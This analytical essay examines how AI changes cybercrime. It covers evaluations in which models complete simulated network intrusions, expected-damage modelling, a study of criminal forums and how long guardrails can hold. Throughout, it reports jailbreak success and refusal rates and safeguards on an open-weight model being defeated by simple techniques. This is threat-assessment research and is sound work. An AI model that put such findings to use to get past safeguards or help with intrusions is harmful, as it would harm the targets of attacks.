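The Gemini result is now outdated. Irregular, which supplied those challenges under its former name, Pattern Labs, has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 22 challenges of the same three types. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of them at least once. In a harder test on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

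The British government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. Its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, contains no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

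If an attempt on a real company also cost $50 and had a 1% chance of success, any victim from whom a criminal could extract more than $5,000 would be worth attacking. The 1% is hypothetical, and we can't get a better figure from the test because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the model a head start. But $50 would deter a gang hoping for a ransom of hundreds of thousands of dollars only if the chance of success were extremely low.

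The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a criminal using the public version would face. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in "jailbreak" tests, which try to get a model to ignore its safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a criminal would need on average about 12 attempts per answer with Astra and between two and three with Sol. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that works once may work again, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. Still, safeguards can remove the saving without stopping every request if they make AI more expensive than renting the same step.

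### From cheaper attacks to more damage

Lower costs harm the public only if they lead to more attacks or worse ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate this directly. Their team, led by the organisation SaferAI, calculates the expected damage from a type of attack as

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

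They first estimate each factor without AI, using data from recent years, and then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. The difference is the uplift, the increase that AI causes relative to the baseline. For the number of attacks, the formula is

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI).

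In a hypothetical example, AI increases the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and each attacker's yearly attempts from 10 to 20. Total attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year, a volume uplift of 3. If the chance of success also rises from 4% to 6% and the harm per successful attack stays the same, expected damage is 4.5 times as high.

The baseline has an advantage over the DeepMind survey because it is based on real attacks by criminals who could already buy services. It therefore reflects the rental market without requiring an estimate of rental prices.

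Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. They gave their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values. The team then drew many random samples from the experts' ranges to get a distribution of expected damage.

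The table shows the results for the best AI available in October 2025. Skill levels range from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Scenario | Attackers' skill | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and business email compromise | 1 | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
| Data theft using purchased credentials | 2 | Higher, through more attacks but no better chance of success |
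| Initial access brokers | 2 | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Higher, with more attackers |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower, with all four factors falling |

The ransomware pattern fits Herley's argument, since the number of attackers grows for small firms and hardly changes for large ones. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but the two falls in the table may come partly from the method. The experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which had a long tail of very high values. Removing that tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

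Simulated experts may also understate the increases. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten.

The phishing result, the largest rise in the table, is also weak because it is extrapolated from technical puzzles. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. All nine scenarios assume that no guardrails limit attackers' access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for others to criticise. The direction of the results is more useful than their size, though it is doubtful for the two scenarios where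 risk fell.

### Costs to everyone else

Direct losses will rise if AI leads to more successful attacks, but AI can also prevent attacks from succeeding. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for suspicious emails, it identified 97% of 363 phishing messages and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is a very small sample. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, which would make it unusable in any office, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. The model also missed about a fifth of the everyday phishing emails, although it caught all those written by experts.

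Indirect losses depend partly on what people learn to distrust. In the phishing study, about 40% of survey respondents who had received AI emails said that personal details made the message more credible. If such details become easy to fake, people may stop trusting them, and strangers with genuine offers will find it harder to get a reply. Better ways of checking who sent a message could reduce this loss, but neither Rodriguez and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues tried to estimate it.

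Defence costs can rise before criminals use a new capability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which it said the risk had changed for all organisations. Its advice includes exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Both measures take staff time, even at organisations that criminals may never attack.

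The cost of automated defence depends heavily on its design. *BlueSTAR* (2026) calculates that having a leading model read every security event on its test network would cost about $37m a year. Condensing the events into a short summary and consulting the model once a minute would cost about $2,000. With either design, the defender has to pay all year round, unlike an attacker, who pays only for the attacks.

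The SaferAI estimates count only the harm from successful attacks as damage. This can include the victim's clean-up, but not spending on prevention or the cost of failed attacks. Murray and colleagues mention that defence costs may rise with the number of attacks, but do not add them to the total.

Suppose a crime does $100m of damage a year and AI doubles the number of attempts. Defenders spend an extra $200m, which halves the attackers' chance of success. Expected damage in the model is still $100m, so AI appears to have made no difference, even though society is spending $200m more. These figures are invented, but for newer computer crimes, where defence already costs several times what criminals take, the costs the model omits could easily exceed the damage it counts.

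## What criminal markets show about AI and skill

Forecasts of how AI will change crime can now be compared with what criminals have done with it. The comparison needs some account of why crimes grow. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, analyse cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. Their framework amounts to six questions about any new scheme:

1. Does the infrastructure that it depends on exist yet?
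2. What does a newcomer need to get started, such as skill or money?
3. How could someone expand it beyond the first few victims?
4. Which bottlenecks get in the way of expansion?
5. Why do defenders fail to stop it?
6. What eventually limits its growth, such as competition for victims?

AI that replaces skill mainly changes the answer to the second question. Suppose, using invented figures, that a type of fraud takes $1m a year from a fixed pool of victims, and that people take it up as long as they can earn at least $8,000 a year. There will then be 125 fraudsters. If AI makes the work so easy that people will do it for $4,000, the number doubles to 250, but victims' total losses stay at $1m. Losses rise only if AI also enlarges the pool, for example by making poorer people worth attacking.

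Criminals also have trouble paying for new technology. A malware gang can't raise venture capital, so it has to fund development from its profits. A Light Blue Touchpaper post about *Silicon den* compares this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

### Two scenarios and 97,895 threads

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used this way of thinking to study how people on cybercrime forums took up generative AI, and set out two scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from a Japanese animated series, AI agents do most of the work that criminals now rent from one another, and somebody sells the whole package as a "crime-gang-in-a-box". In "Vibercrime", named after "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it), novices can start more easily and skilled coders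 can look after more projects, but criminals go on buying and selling much the same services.

The data came from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. The search words also included "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads probably had little to do with AI.

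A topic model, a program that groups texts with similar meanings, sorted the threads into 122 topics. The researchers identified 11 as being about AI, and found that they never drew more than 100 threads a month. They then read about 3,200 threads. They chose 600 of these at random, half of them spread across the topics. An AI model had picked out the rest as discussions of vibe coding, but about a fifth of its picks were irrelevant. When it labelled a thread as describing someone who had overcome a barrier, it was almost always wrong. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

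Four-fifths of the threads in the main sample came from a search for people discussing coding with AI. If novices were becoming competent malware authors, that search should have turned up some of their posts.

### Little help for novices

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of novices succeeding in this way. Most beginners on the forums use scripts that other people wrote, which sellers offer cheaply or give away once the scripts stop working well. AI can hardly undercut these prices, and using it takes more knowledge than running a ready-made script, because the user has to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong. When one forum member posted a guide to disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that threat analysts facing such work could go home after an hour.

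People who could already program did save time. They used chatbots in place of web searches and reference sheets, mostly for ordinary programming and often in their legitimate jobs, but spent some of the saved time checking the code. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

Chatbots sold specifically to criminals disappointed their buyers too. The best-known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023, and sellers advertised similar products on most major forums until late 2024. Most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. People claiming to have developed one such product said it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results without it. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) reports that WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, and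 other sellers then used the name for their own products.

Newcomers also go to forums for company. Hughes and colleagues argue that people learn cybercrime partly by joining a community, and that a chatbot willing to explain hacking doesn't replace the community. Many members complained when others filled the forums with AI-written posts.

### Where AI caught on

AI spread furthest in schemes that already relied on automation and earned very little per attempt. One is search spam, in which people fill websites with cheap text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising revenue. Others include running fake social media accounts, romance scams and selling sexual conversations while posing as somebody else. Some members used chatbots to write e-books for sale. Such schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still took a lot of manual editing.

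These businesses show the effects of saturation. Search spammers complained of falling revenue from 2024 onwards, partly because Google had begun to answer queries with AI summaries. They responded by producing more pages with AI, which adds to the glut. In the romance trade, sellers thought that potential customers had moved to companion chatbots or had grown suspicious of automated messages. AI had made messages cheap to produce, and buyers had started paying extra for a human. One member advised another, who worked with a real woman, to advertise that she was real and raise the price.

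This partly agrees with the SaferAI estimates, in which phishing and business email compromise had the largest increase in risk. Forum members did find AI more useful for deception than for hacking. But the study offers little evidence on fraud against companies, where the sums are larger, because forum members mostly discussed news reports about it. Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups carry out this kind of fraud elsewhere.

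They also found almost no discussion of AI agents that run servers, manage botnets or move stolen money. Such agents could ease the shortage of people willing to do tedious maintenance, but as of December 2025 nobody on these forums seemed to be selling them.

### What guardrails did

From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for the leading chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. They had more success with models they could download, but found these slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails reduce misuse even when people can get round them, because it is hard to build a large business on jailbreaks that may soon stop working.

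In spring 2023, one group charged $1 a picture to turn photographs of women into fake nudes. People pay for such a service only if making the picture themselves is too much trouble, so the researchers suggest tracking prices to measure how well guardrails work. In early 2026, the image generator of Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people, and the resulting abuse led to calls to ban the platform. Safeguards had apparently kept many people from trying this before, even though a specialist could evade them for a dollar.

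### Who doesn't post

Hughes and colleagues argue that although successful criminals may keep quiet about their methods, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on AI if it worked well, as happened with earlier innovations. The argument is reasonable for specialist tools but weaker for general-purpose AI. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use agents from ordinary AI companies. A criminal who can subscribe to a suitable product has no reason to buy one on a forum, so criminal use of AI could grow without creating the market the researchers looked for.

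The topic model also left 43.7% of threads on six forum boards devoted to AI without a topic. It would be especially likely to miss new uses of AI, because it needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic. The hand-read samples reduce this problem but could still miss something rare.

The study is good evidence that chatbots did not turn many forum novices into capable criminals in three years. The forums are open to anyone, however, so the findings do not extend to closed ransomware groups or states. The sample also ends in December 2025, before the release of models that can carry out complete attacks in tests, so the study can't show the effects of those models.

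### Lone operators and a surge in advertisements

AI companies can see misuse that never reaches a forum. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking and fraud. The most alarming reading of the report is the headline of Riley (2026), *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*.

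Such reports show what some offenders have managed to do, but not how often it happens. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The company has an interest in appearing vigilant, and dramatic cases also advertise how capable its models are. But only one case, in which people copied a model's abilities, involved its most powerful classes of model, so the cases may understate what criminals could do with those.

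A lone operator may also be skilled. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework that one developer built quickly with a commercial AI coding tool. Analysts at first thought a coordinated team had built it. In this case, AI replaced colleagues rather than expertise. If this became common, skilled criminals would need fewer partners and rented services, and the service trade could shrink even as the number of attacks grew. Check Point sells security products, but its account is more believable because it admits that analysts misjudged the malware.

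Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, counted advertisements instead. According to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026), it searched Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets, and found 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, a 39-fold increase. This does not contradict the forum study, because Halcyon's count begins just as that study ends and covers Telegram, where Hughes and colleagues think some communities may have moved.

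But the number of posts is a poor measure of use. One seller can post the same advertisement many times, and a product may have no buyers or may not work. Halcyon found that WormGPT was the leading brand among chatbots without guardrails, but Rapid7 says copycats have taken over the name. The security firm Sophos collected similar advertisements and says it did not validate the sellers' claims. The rise from 38 is also less informative than it looks, because December may have been unusually quiet. Sales figures or repeat customers would be better evidence of demand.

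In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, written in September, security practitioner Sanabria (2026) says attackers are using AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of some attacks. He had not seen an increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. He explains that opportunistic criminals still earn enough from old flaws that they have little reason to pay for new ones, even at a low price.

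### Can AI be seen in the losses?

If AI had greatly increased crime, victims should be losing more money. Americans reported losing about $20.9bn to online scams and cybercrime in 2025, according to FBI figures in TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026). They lost $632m to AI-powered investment scams that year, according to Chowdhury's *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (2026). Sohail's *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (2026) puts American consumers' losses to scams involving AI at close to $1bn, less than a twentieth of the FBI total.

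That fraction could be much too low, because a victim can report the use of AI only after noticing it. Victims may notice that a voice was cloned, but they can't tell from a well-written email whether AI wrote it. The fraction could also exaggerate AI's effect, because a complaint form can't record what would have happened without AI. A fraudster who used a chatbot to write an investment pitch might have taken the same money with a pitch copied from a forum.

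Most victims never report the crime. If Americans lose $150bn a year, the figure in TechSpot's headline, they report about 14% of it. A rise in reporting to 16% would add $3bn to the official total, three times the losses linked to AI, without any additional crime. Other estimates leave even more room for error. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares a record $15.9bn in reported scams with estimates of more than $500bn a year.

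Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before it. But many other things changed in those years, including cryptocurrency prices, which affect how many people invest and how much a theft is worth. Europol's count of active ransomware brands has a similar problem, since a new brand may result from AI, leaked source code or a quarrel within an older gang.

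### How long guardrails can hold

A developer can monitor people who use a model on its servers, ban those who misuse it and improve the guardrails as weaknesses appear. It loses these powers over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can often also undo the training that makes such a model refuse harmful requests. Guardrails on the leading closed models can therefore delay criminals' access to a capability only until an open-weight model has the same capability.

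In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. Its score fell between those of two OpenAI models released in March (157) and April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model will match them in about April or May 2027, though some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

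The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. It used different tests and earlier models, so the two results do not show that the gap has since widened. The lag is shorter on general benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind at the start of December.

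The delay for criminals could be shorter than the lag if they get round the guardrails on a closed model. It could also be longer, because criminals still have to work out how to use a new model. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far into the network.

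GLM-5.3 is an early test of what happens when the delay runs out. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts and never defeated those of Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That is about a third of the average price of an exploit package on the Russian forum that Allodi studied. The comparison is loose because the goods differ and experts ran Epoch's test, but it suggests that AI can now produce at least some exploits for less than the market price.

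It is less clear whether cheaper exploits have led to more crime. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had caused little visible change more than a month after its release. "Black October" then brought a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws and more reports of hacks. By the end of the month, Lambert still largely held his view but was nervous about it. Disclosures are an ambiguous sign of crime because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. They create extra work either way, and Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were already under strain.
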